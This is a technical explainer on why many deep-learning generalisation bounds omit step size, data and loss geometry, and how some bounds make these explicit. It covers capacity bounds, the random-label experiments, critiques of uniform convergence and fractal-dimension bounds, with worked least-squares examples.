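# Why many generalisation bounds hide step size, data and problem geometry, and how some make them explicit

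## What makes a generalisation bound implicit or explicit

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a trained model can perform on new data than on its training data. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) traces the modern theory to the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis from the late 1960s onwards and to Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of "probably approximately correct" learning. Interest revived in the 2010s, when neural networks with far more adjustable weights than training examples predicted well, which the older bounds could not explain. Many of the bounds proved since then are implicit, meaning they contain a quantity that nobody can calculate from the choices made before training, such as how large a step to take at each update. In an explicit bound, every term is a stated function of those choices,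 the data and the shape of the loss.

### Risk, gap and training algorithm

Let $w$ be the weights of a model and $z$ one example, such as a labelled picture. A loss function $\ell(w,z)$ measures the model's error on that example. The population risk $F(w)$ is the expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk $\hat F(w)$ is the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The generalisation gap is $F(w)-\hat F(w)$. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, start from the identity that population risk equals empirical risk plus this gap. Training reduces the empirical risk, and a bound has to control the gap. This setup assumes that training and future examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026) point out in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* that nobody can verify this assumption,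 even in principle.

In a typical case from Hardt and Recht, an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights was trained on 50,000 labelled pictures without any explicit measure against overfitting. It classified every training picture correctly and 85.75 per cent of the test pictures. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the empirical risk was 0 and the population risk about 0.14, so the gap between them was also about 0.14.

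Engineers usually train such models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. At step $k$ the algorithm picks a random batch $\Omega_k$ of $b$ training examples and moves the weights a little way against the gradient of the loss on that batch:

$$w_k = w_{k-1} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in\Omega_k}\nabla\ell(w_{k-1},z_i).$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Besides $\eta$ and $b$, the engineer chooses the number of steps $T$ and often the strength $\lambda$ of weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. These settings are called the algorithm's hyperparameters.

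The simplest bound covers a model that somebody picked before looking at the training data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$F(w)-\hat F(w)\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.0055. The classifier's actual gap was about 26 times larger. This does not contradict the inequality, which does not apply to weights that depend on the training data, as trained weights always do. A bound for a trained model needs another term to account for that dependence, and this term tends to be implicit.

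### The complaint of 2021

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, gave a generalisation bound that used a fractal dimension of the training path where older theory used the number of weights. Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, called this bound implicit because it "cannot be related to algorithm hyperparameters, problem geometry, or data". To make it explicit, they bounded the dimension in terms of step size, batch size and curvature.

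"Problem geometry" means the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Two constants usually summarise it. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how steeply the loss can rise as the weights move. The smoothness constant $G$ limits how sharply the loss can bend. It is the largest curvature, found from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The data may enter a bound through their whole distribution or through a summary, such as the greatest length $R$ of an input vector.

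The step size did have some connection with the 2020 bound. Şimşekli and colleagues mention in a footnote a result that two teams, one of them including Şimşekli, had just proved: SGD with a large $\eta$ or a small $b$ can settle into a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which very large values are not rare. Their own theory links heavier tails to a smaller dimension. So there is a qualitative route from step size to gap. What is missing is a formula, and without one nobody can put in 0.1 and then 0.2 and compare the results. (The word "implicit" here has nothing to do with "implicit regularisation", the tendency of a training algorithm to favour some solutions without any explicit penalty.)

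Many other bounds have the same trouble. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, fit almost all the bounds of this family into one template, which holds up to constant factors:

$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity}+\text{data dependence}+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The complexity term measures the size or intricacy of the set of weights that training visits. The data-dependence term measures how strongly that set depends on the particular training sample, often as mutual information. Either term may be implicit. Leroux and colleagues call the data-dependence term "essentially intractable" for SGD and Adam on deep networks, and they know of no usable bound on it for the optimisers used in practice. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) add in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that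 it can be infinite.

### Why a missing step size matters

Suppose an engineer has trained a model with $\eta=0.1$ and wonders whether $\eta=0.2$ would narrow the generalisation gap. To answer this with an implicit bound, the engineer has to train again at 0.2 and measure the quantity the bound depends on in both runs. Testing the two trained models on held-out examples would take less work and give a better answer. The measurement may still have scientific interest, for example if the dimension of the training path follows the gap over many runs.

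Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. In their view, a validation set measures generalisation after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises, whereas a good bound should predict behaviour over a wide range of conditions and help people design new systems.

Gastpar and colleagues also proved that bounds are less accurate when they leave out the algorithm and the data. If an algorithm ignores its training set and always returns the same predictor, its training error is an excellent estimate of its population risk, by the Hoeffding argument above. Another algorithm might arrive at the same predictor by searching for anything that fits the sample, and then the training error is a much less reliable estimate. A formula that uses only the training set and the finished predictor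 must give the same value in both cases. The result applies to classes of predictors whose VC dimension $d$ (the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way) is at least twice the sample size. For these classes, any such formula fails to come reliably within about 1/8 of the population risk on at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. Even a bound designed for a particular algorithm cannot be tight on every distribution if the algorithm learns a sufficiently rich class well. Tight bounds are still possible for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data.

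They acknowledge that scholars disagree about which published bounds the theorem covers. The objection also differs from the one in 2021. The theorem does not rule out bounds that contain a mutual information between weights and data, because that quantity depends on the algorithm. In practice, though, nobody can use the dependence in the form these bounds give it.

### Four questions to put to a bound

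1. Is each term a stated function of the settings, the data and the curvature of the loss?
2. Can one evaluate the bound before training?
3. Do the assumptions hide a dependence, for instance in a "constant" that changes with $\eta$?
4. Is the resulting number below the trivial value?

In the first question, "stated" means given by a formula. The settings, the data and the random choice of batches determine the trained weights, so the norm of the weights is trivially a function of them. But finding its value by running the training does not give a formula. A bound based on the number of weights in the network passes because all its terms are known, but it does not contain $\eta$, so it gives no more help with the step size than an implicit bound does.

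A second distinction comes from numerical analysis, where a priori error estimates contain a norm of the true solution and a posteriori estimates contain a norm of the computed solution. E, Ma and Wu (2018) borrowed this distinction in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* and observed that most of the recent bounds for neural networks were a posteriori. For step size and batch size, a slightly different division is useful, between before-training bounds, which can be evaluated from the settings and data alone, and after-training bounds, which need the trained weights or the training path.

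A short argument turns a bound with norms fixed in advance into an after-training bound, and *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) sets it out for networks with many layers. For a single norm it runs as follows. A theorem covers all weights of norm at most $s$, where $s$ is fixed in advance, and fails with probability at most $\delta$. Take an increasing list of limits $s_1<s_2<\dots$, apply the theorem to each, and allow the $i$-th application a failure probability of $\delta/(i(i+1))$. Since

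$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{i(i+1)}=1,$$

the failure probabilities add up to $\delta$, and all the inequalities hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. After training, one finds the smallest $s_i$ that is no less than the norm of the trained weights and uses that inequality. The cost is slight, because $\log(1/\delta)$ merely becomes $\log(i(i+1)/\delta)$. But whatever the step size did to the weights now enters through the index $i$, and nobody knows $i$ until the run is over.

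An a priori estimate can also be impossible to compute in practice. The one that E and colleagues proved contains a norm of the target function, the relationship the network is supposed to learn, and nobody knows that norm outside artificial examples. The estimate does not contain $\eta$ or $b$, because it concerns the exact minimiser of a penalised loss, whatever method finds it. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) compares the two kinds of bound. A posteriori bounds readily yield numbers, but they control only the generalisation gap and leave out how well the network can approximate the target. A priori estimates cover the whole risk, but their numerical values are less satisfactory.

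Some bounds are only partly explicit. Tuci and colleagues replace the coupling term with a stability parameter, which limits how much the training path can change when some training examples are replaced. For a version of SGD whose step sizes shrink at least as fast as $c/k$, they write this parameter in terms of $c$, $T$, $n$, $L$, $G$ and the radius of the region that holds the weights. Their bounds still depend on the complexity of the path, so they are "fully computable", as the paper describes them, but only after the run, when that complexity can be measured.

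Readers most easily forget the third question. The 2021 bound of Camuto and colleagues contains a constant $M$, which measures how far the geometry of SGD's final distribution depends on the particular sample. In their least-squares example, the limit on the dimension falls as the batch size $b$ grows, but this does not show that larger batches always help. As $b$ approaches $n$, SGD loses its randomness and the data alone determine where it ends. Camuto and colleagues warn that $M$ can then become arbitrarily large and make the bound useless. In their experiments they could not evaluate the term with $M$ and tested only the other term.

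Constants can also change when researchers compute a bound's value. The experiments in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) concern a PAC-Bayes bound, a type that compares the distribution of the trained weights with one chosen before training. Where the theorem requires a supremum over all permitted weights, the experiments used the largest value observed during training. That value is specific to a run and its learning rate $\eta$, so the result is strictly no longer the bound that the theorem guarantees. The bound rose slightly with batch size $b$ at a learning rate of 0.01 (as $b^{0.078}$) but fell at 0.05 (as $b^{-0.152}$), so the trend at one learning rate did not hold at the other. The substitution may not have caused this reversal, since optimising the bound's free parameters makes all its terms depend on one another.

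The fourth question is about vacuous bounds, which are too large to rule anything out. For an error rate, the obvious threshold is 1. Gastpar and colleagues use a stricter threshold, calling a bound vacuous if it doesn't guarantee a lower error than random guessing, whose error is 0.9 for ten equally common classes. E and colleagues cite calculations for real two-layer networks in which the best after-training bounds were on the order of $10^5$, far above both thresholds.

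### Explicit, computable and tight

A bound may be explicit without being tight. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) includes a limit on the distance between the final weights of two runs of gradient descent on a convex loss, where the training sets differ in one example:

$$4L\sqrt{T}\,\eta+\frac{4LT\eta}{n}.$$

The bound depends only on $L$, $T$, $\eta$ and $n$, so anyone can evaluate it before training. With $L=1$, $\eta=0.1$, $T=1{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$, the loss on an example could differ by up to about 12.7 between the two runs, which is uninformative if the loss cannot exceed 1. More data would not help, because the first term does not contain $n$.

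A bound can also be non-vacuous without capturing differences between optimisers. Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven things to ask of a theory of generalisation, treating sensitivity to the optimiser and its settings as separate from being non-vacuous, efficiently computable and rigorous. Their own PAC-Bayes bound gave non-vacuous values in tests of 19 network architectures on five image datasets, and followed the real error as the data and the architecture changed. They concede that it does not cover differences between optimisers. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, moved further from explicit bounds and obtained "remarkably precise" estimates of generalisation empirically from unlabelled data, without any measure of complexity.

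An engineer who wants a trustworthy number is better served by a non-vacuous bound or an empirical estimate. Understanding how the step size affects generalisation requires an explicit bound, and the effect it predicts must be checked separately.

### An example problem

Least squares with weight decay is simple enough that everything in the 2021 complaint has a known value. Example $i$ consists of an input vector $a_i$ and a number $y_i$ to predict, and the loss is

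$$\ell(w,z_i)=\tfrac12\left(a_i^{\top}w-y_i\right)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Let the inputs have length at most $R=1$ and the $y_i$ lie between −1 and 1. Take $n=10{,}000$, $b=100$, $\eta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, which gives 100 batches. The penalty is the same in the population risk and the empirical risk, so it cancels from the gap between them.

Camuto and colleagues treat this problem under the condition $\eta<1/(R^2+\lambda)$. The upper limit is about 0.91 here, so a step size of 0.5 qualifies. The Hessian of the loss on any batch has eigenvalues between 0.1 and 1.1 for all weights, which gives $G=1.1$. In a neural network the curvature changes with the weights, which causes much of the difficulty of explicit bounds.

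A squared loss gets steeper further from its minimum, so no single Lipschitz constant $L$ holds everywhere, and Camuto and colleagues rely on the weights staying in a bounded region. If training starts from zero, each step multiplies the length of $w$ by at most $1-\eta\lambda=0.95$ and then adds at most $\eta R=0.5$, so the length never exceeds $0.5/0.05=10$. Within that region the gradient of the loss has length at most $(10+1)+0.1\times10=12$. The worst-case $L$ is therefore 12, and taking $L=1$ is a convention that keeps the arithmetic simple.

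The convention matters more for some bounds than for others. In the bound of Camuto and colleagues, $L$ appears only inside a logarithm, while a bound proportional to $L^2$ would be 144 times larger at the worst-case value. $L$ also depends on the weight decay $\lambda$. Halving $\lambda$ to 0.05 doubles the radius of the region to 20 and raises the worst-case $L$ to 22, so listing $L$ and $\lambda$ as separate quantities in a formula understates the effect of weight decay.

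## How capacity bounds lose the training algorithm

Hoeffding's inequality does not cover trained weights, because they depend on the training data. The classical remedy is to prove the inequality for every model that training might return, so that it also holds for the one it does return. Learning theorists call this guarantee uniform convergence and the resulting bounds capacity bounds, because the bounds grow with the size, or capacity, of the class of models.

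### From one model to a whole class

Suppose the class contains $K$ models. Allow Hoeffding's inequality to fail with probability $\delta/K$ for each of them. The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ (the union bound), so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

$$F(w)-\hat F(w)\le\sqrt{\frac{\log K+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.010 for a thousand models and 0.013 for a million, so choosing among a few candidates adds little to the bound. For a neural network with 1,649,402 weights stored in 32 bits each, $\log K$ is about 36.6 million and the bound is 19. The actual gap for such a network was 0.14, and the bound would fall to that value only if the network had about 90 weights.

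The algorithm disappears in a single line of this argument. Write $\hat w$ for the trained weights and $\mathcal W$ for the class:

$$F(\hat w)-\hat F(\hat w)\;\le\;\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}\big(F(w)-\hat F(w)\big).$$

The left-hand side depends on $\eta$, $b$, $T$, $\lambda$ and the order of the batches, because $\hat w$ does. The right-hand side depends on none of these, because $w$ ranges over the whole class. It still depends on the data distribution, but the next line uses Hoeffding's inequality to give a bound that holds for every distribution and depends only on $K$ and $n$.

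Weights that vary continuously need one more step, a cover. This is a finite set of points such that every $w$ in the class lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. Moving $w$ to the nearest point changes each of the two risks by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the union bound over the points extends to the whole class at an extra cost of $2L\varepsilon$. A ball of radius $r$ in $p$ dimensions has a cover of at most $(3r/\varepsilon)^p$ points. If the loss varies over a range $B$, the result is

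$$\text{gap}\le 2L\varepsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{p\log(3r/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the least-squares problem with weight decay, the weights stay within a radius of $\eta R/(\eta\lambda)=R/\lambda=10$. The step size cancels, and every permitted $\eta$, every $b$ and every $T$ give the same ball and the same bound. With 20 weights, $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 5.7, using $L=11$ and $B=60.5$ for the loss without the penalty, which cancels from the gap. By comparison, a model that predicts zero for every input never has a loss above 0.5.

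For classifiers, the VC dimension $d$ can replace $\log K$. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes it as the logarithm of the class's "intrinsic" cardinality. In networks of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, $d$ is of the order of depth times the number of weights. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the bound can be non-vacuous only if $n$ grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. The constants loosen the bound further. One version, which *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) quotes for two-class problems, is $72\sqrt{d/n}$. Even if $d$ were only the number of weights, this would be about 414 for the network above, while the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1.

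### The random-label experiments

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that poor constants are not the only problem with these bounds. They gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a random label from the ten classes and trained standard networks with unchanged hyperparameters. The network with 1,649,402 weights again classified every training picture correctly. Its test accuracy fell from 85.75 to 9.78 per cent, no better than guessing, so the gap rose from 0.14 to 0.90. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels without retuning.

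Zhang and colleagues used the same class and the same $n$ with true and with random labels. A bound that depends only on these must therefore give the same value in both cases, and that value must be at least 0.90 to be valid for random labels. Adding the step size and the batch size would not help, because they were also kept the same. Only the labels changed, so a bound that separates the two cases must depend on the data or on something that training derives from the data.

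Zhang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Rademacher complexity, a measure of capacity that retains the training inputs:

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $h$ ranges over the class. It measures how well the class can fit coin flips, and a class that fits random labels perfectly scores close to 1, the trivial value. Nor does it take a deep network to do so. They constructed a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+q$ weights that can produce any labelling of $n$ examples with $q$ coordinates each.

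*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment is evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small set of simple models inside a huge class. Such a set would have failed to fit the random labels, and the training error would have been high. Zhang and colleagues also found that weight decay did not explain generalisation, since without data augmentation it raised the same network's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 86.03 per cent.

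### Norms and margins

Norm bounds replace the number of weights with their size. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of the best known. The margin of a prediction is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For every margin $\gamma>0$ and every network, up to logarithmic factors and the usual $\log(1/\delta)$ term,

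$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;\text{share of training examples with margin at most }\gamma\;+\;\frac{R\,S(w)}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

The spectral complexity $S(w)$ is the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector) times a correction for how far the weights are from a reference network. The proof covers one layer at a time, bounds the error that each cover causes in the later layers, and uses the resulting cover to bound the Rademacher complexity. This argument applies to networks whose norms obey limits fixed in advance. Applying the result to an increasing list of limits, as before, extends it to every norm.

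The bound is therefore evaluated after training. Both $\eta$ and $T$ affect $S(w)$ and $\gamma$, but the theorem gives no formula for how. When Bartlett and colleagues trained with plain SGD at $\eta=0.01$, the norms kept growing throughout training, even after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the norms by the margin removed that growth. The normalised margins were clearly smaller with random labels than with true ones, so the bound does depend on the data, through the weights.

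The bound is still enormous. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a value of 12,557 for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs. Newer capacity bounds use finer properties of the trained network. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the norms with an effective dimension of the learned features, which is small if a few directions carry most of their variation. But the features are known only after training.

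The a priori estimate of E and colleagues avoids the run by deriving the norm from the target function. Their network has two layers and $m$ units, and the training loss includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the path norm, a sum over units of the products of incoming and outgoing weights. Let $N$ be the Barron norm of the target function, which measures how large the weights of a two-layer network must be to represent it. Some network with path norm at most $2N$ approximates the target with squared error at most $3N^2/m$. The minimiser of the penalised loss does at least as well as this network on that loss, so its own path norm cannot be much larger. Without noise, and with $N$ at least 1, the population risk is then at most a constant times

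$$\frac{N^2}{m}+\lambda N+\frac{N+\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)}}{\sqrt n},\qquad \lambda\ge4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2q)}{n}}.$$

For $q=100$ input coordinates and $n=10{,}000$, the smallest permitted $\lambda$ is 0.13. Weight-size regularisation and the target function again appear explicitly in the bound, but $\eta$, $b$ and $T$ do not.

In *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) constructed weights with zero training loss directly, without any gradient descent, for cases with no more training examples than input coordinates. Their bound therefore has no step size, but it does include the geometry of the data, through the distances between training and test points, along with the norms of the weights. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it came within 22 per cent of the true test error on average.

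### The case against uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that generalisation bounds can be large and also increase with the number of training examples, $n$. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST with $\eta=0.1$ and $b=1$, stopping once 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As $n$ grew, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. They evaluated the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a closely related one from *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017). Both grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of about 4.8, because the norms in them increased faster than $\sqrt n$. The bounds behaved better with larger batches,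 although neither has a term for batch size.

They then asked whether a smaller class would fix this, and took the smallest possible one, which contains only the models that the algorithm returns on typical training sets. Their linear example shows how uniform convergence fails even for this class. Each input has a signal part, $2y\mathbf u$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and the vector $\mathbf u$ has length $1/\sqrt n$, and a noise part, which is Gaussian in $D$ dimensions with expected squared length 32. The algorithm starts from zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. This produces signal weights $2n\mathbf u$ and noise weights equal to the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

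On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the score in favour of the correct class. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 if $D=1{,}000n$, so errors are very rare. If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set, the signal still contributes 4, but each reversed vector contributes about −32 because the weights contain a copy of the original. The classifier therefore gets the entire reversed set wrong.

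Uniform convergence fails here because the noise is symmetric, which makes reversed sets as probable as ordinary ones. The guarantee may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, but it must exclude the same sets for all models. If $\delta\le1/4$, at least half of all training sets remain along with their reversed versions. For each such pair, the model trained on the original set has a population risk near 0 but an average loss of 1 on the reversed set, so the uniform bound must be close to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained with $\eta=0.1$ and $b=64$ to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as $n$ grew, yet it misclassified every point of a set made by moving each training example to the other sphere and switching its label.

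The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which control the gap in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The result is also consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that learnability concerns a whole class on all distributions, while the examples concern one algorithm on one distribution.

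Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the technique can work at one remove. They compare the trained model $\hat w$ with a surrogate $Q$ and split the expected gap into

$$\mathbb E[F(\hat w)-F(Q)]+\mathbb E[F(Q)-\hat F(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat F(Q)-\hat F(\hat w)].$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. In linear regression with more weights than examples, provably no class that contains the trained model with high probability has a vanishing uniform bound. Such a bound does exist for the surrogate, which is the smallest set of weights that fits the training data once the label noise is removed. The other two terms need separate arguments, so uniform convergence explains only part of the gap.

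Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, kept the trained model and restricted the class to weights with zero training error. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs $x$, every such $w$ of length at most $r$ has a population risk of at most about $r^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2/n$. Under conditions on the spread of the input variances, the shortest interpolating weights have length at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/\mathbb E\|x\|^2}$, where $w^*$ are the true weights and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Substituting this for $r$ gives

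$$F(\hat w)\lesssim\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\mathbb E\|x\|^2/n}\Big)^2.$$

This depends only on the data. The step size does not appear because gradient descent started from zero reaches these same weights at any $\eta$ for which it converges.

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* that one-sided uniform convergence also fails if a bound has to work for a family of distributions, as do classical margin bounds. In the linear example, and in a two-layer network learning a quadratic rule, any classifier whose margin is close to the largest achievable generalises once the signal is strong enough, but one with half that margin may fail completely. A classical bound only doubles when the margin halves, so it is a poor guide near the maximum margin, which unregularised gradient descent tends towards.

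### Shrinking the class to what training can reach

The replies suggest building the algorithm into the class before taking the supremum, which is a more direct fix. One version admits only weights whose curvature is below roughly $2/\eta$, the limit above which gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable. Others follow the training path.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks so wide that training barely moves any single unit. Gradient descent then behaves like a linear method whose properties depend on a matrix $H$ computed from the inputs alone. For inputs of length 1,

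$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i^\top x_j)\big)}{2\pi},\qquad \text{test error}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbf y^\top H^{-1}\mathbf y}{n}},$$

where $\mathbf y$ is the list of training labels. Anyone can evaluate this before training, and it passes the random-label test. The diagonal entries of $H$ are all 1/2, so its eigenvalues average 1/2. For independent random labels of $\pm1$ the average of $\mathbf y^\top H^{-1}\mathbf y$ is then at least $2n$, which corresponds to a bound of 2. If instead the labels line up with an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 500, and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.063. Arora and colleagues found a clear difference between true and random labels on MNIST and CIFAR.

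The bound depends on the data in full but not on the step size. The step size must be at most of the order of $s/n^2$, where $s$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. Below that limit it affects only the speed of training, and the loss after $k$ steps is about $\tfrac12\|(I-\eta H)^k\mathbf y\|^2$. The batch size $b$ does not appear because the method uses all examples at every step, and curvature enters only through $s$ in the conditions. These conditions are severe, since the required width grows as $n^6$, and $n^6$ is $10^{24}$ for 10,000 examples. E and colleagues cite work showing that networks trained in this regime do no better than the corresponding kernel method.

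Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers*, did obtain a formula with $\eta$ in it. Suppose the loss on each example has curvature between $\mu>0$ and $G$. An SGD step on one example then brings any two weight vectors closer together by a factor of at least

$$c=\sqrt{1-2\mu\eta+\mu G\eta^2},\qquad 0<\eta<2/G.$$

After $k$ steps the starting point hardly matters, and the position depends, to within a small error, only on which examples SGD drew in those $k$ steps. There are $n^k$ possible sequences, so $n^k$ points cover everything that SGD can reach from then on, however many weights the model has. With $k=\log(2Lrn)/\log(1/c)$, rounded up, the union bound gives

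$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{Bk+1}{n}+B\sqrt{\frac{k\log n+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every step from the $k$-th onwards.

In the least-squares problem, with batches of one example, $\mu=\lambda=0.1$, $G=1.1$, $L=12$, $r=10$ and $B=60.5$. A step size of 0.5 gives $k=391$ and a bound of 28. The bound is 38 at $\eta=0.25$ and 25 at $\eta=0.9$. Larger steps, up to $1/G$, give smaller bounds because they reduce the influence of earlier steps faster. All these values are vacuous. The ordinary cover gave 5.7 with 20 weights, and the localised one is better only above about 530 weights. But the localised bound again depends on step size, weight decay and curvature, so it can be used to compare step sizes. It depends on the inputs only through the constants, and $b$ is fixed at 1.

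Park and colleagues extend the argument to losses made of $P$ strongly convex pieces. This adds a $\log P$ inside the square root and an error term for losses that only approximately have this form. Applying the bound to a neural network would require determining $P$, another property of the loss surface.

Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, simplified the proof with a different reachable set. They take two independent samples of size $n$ and form every training set that uses, at each position, the example from one or the other. The algorithm's outputs on these $2^n$ sets form the class. The standard estimate based only on the size of this class is $B\sqrt{2\log2}\approx1.18B$, which is more than the range of the loss, so the bound is useful only if many of the outputs lie close together. The contraction of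 SGD is one way to prove that they do.

Strong convexity is a lot to ask of a neural network. Chen and colleagues did without it by studying gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. They measure the similarity of two examples by multiplying their loss gradients and integrating along the training path, which gives a kernel that depends on the path. For a loss between 0 and 1, the main term of their bound is

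$$\Gamma=\frac2n\sqrt{\hat F(w_0)-\hat F(w_\tau)}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^\tau\|\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i)\|^2\,dt},$$

where $\tau$ is training time, corresponding to $\eta T$ for small steps. The data come in through the gradients, and in the cat-and-dog experiment $\Gamma$ increased with the share of random labels, as the gap did. But evaluating it requires the whole path. Since no gradient is longer than $L$, one can replace $\Gamma$ with the cruder $2L\sqrt{\tau/n}$, which needs no run. With $L=1$, $\eta=0.1$, $T=1{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$ this is 0.09. The full bound adds a remainder that can be of the same order, with an unstated constant, and there the smoothness constant $G$ matters.

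The version for random batches contains $b$ explicitly, but its remainder grows as $\tau/\sqrt n$. Since $\eta$ appears only in $\tau$, doubling the step size and halving the number of steps leaves the cruder bound unchanged, so that bound cannot capture any separate effect of large steps. Chen and colleagues leave large learning rates to future work.

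## Bounds from the fractal dimension of the training path

Covering a ball of weights means covering all of it, even though training traces only a thin path through it. Şimşekli and colleagues covered only that path, so their bound depends on the path's fractal dimension instead of the number of weights.

### Counting balls

Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that cover a set. A line segment needs about $1/\varepsilon$ balls and a filled square about $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the exponent is the ordinary dimension. The box-counting dimension extends this to any bounded set:

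$$\dim=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After $k$ rounds there are $2^k$ pieces of length $3^{-k}$. The set's dimension is therefore $k\log2/(k\log3)=\log2/\log3$, about 0.63, between the dimension of a few isolated points (0) and that of a line (1).

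The Hausdorff dimension is defined using covers whose pieces can differ in size. For each exponent $s$, we raise the diameter of each piece to the power $s$, add up the results, and find the smallest possible total as the pieces shrink. The dimension is the value of $s$ below which this total tends to infinity and above which it tends to zero. For the Cantor set, covering with $2^k$ intervals of length $3^{-k}$ gives a total of $2^k\cdot3^{-ks}=(2/3^s)^k$. This switches from growing to shrinking with $k$ at $3^s=2$, so the dimension is again 0.63.

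The two dimensions can differ. The rational numbers between 0 and 1 have box-counting dimension 1, because they come arbitrarily close to every point of the interval. Their Hausdorff dimension is 0, because one can list them and enclose each in an interval as small as one likes. Covering arguments need the box-counting dimension, but Şimşekli and colleagues state their results in terms of the Hausdorff dimension, so they assume the path is regular enough for the two to agree.

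### From heavy-tailed noise to a bound

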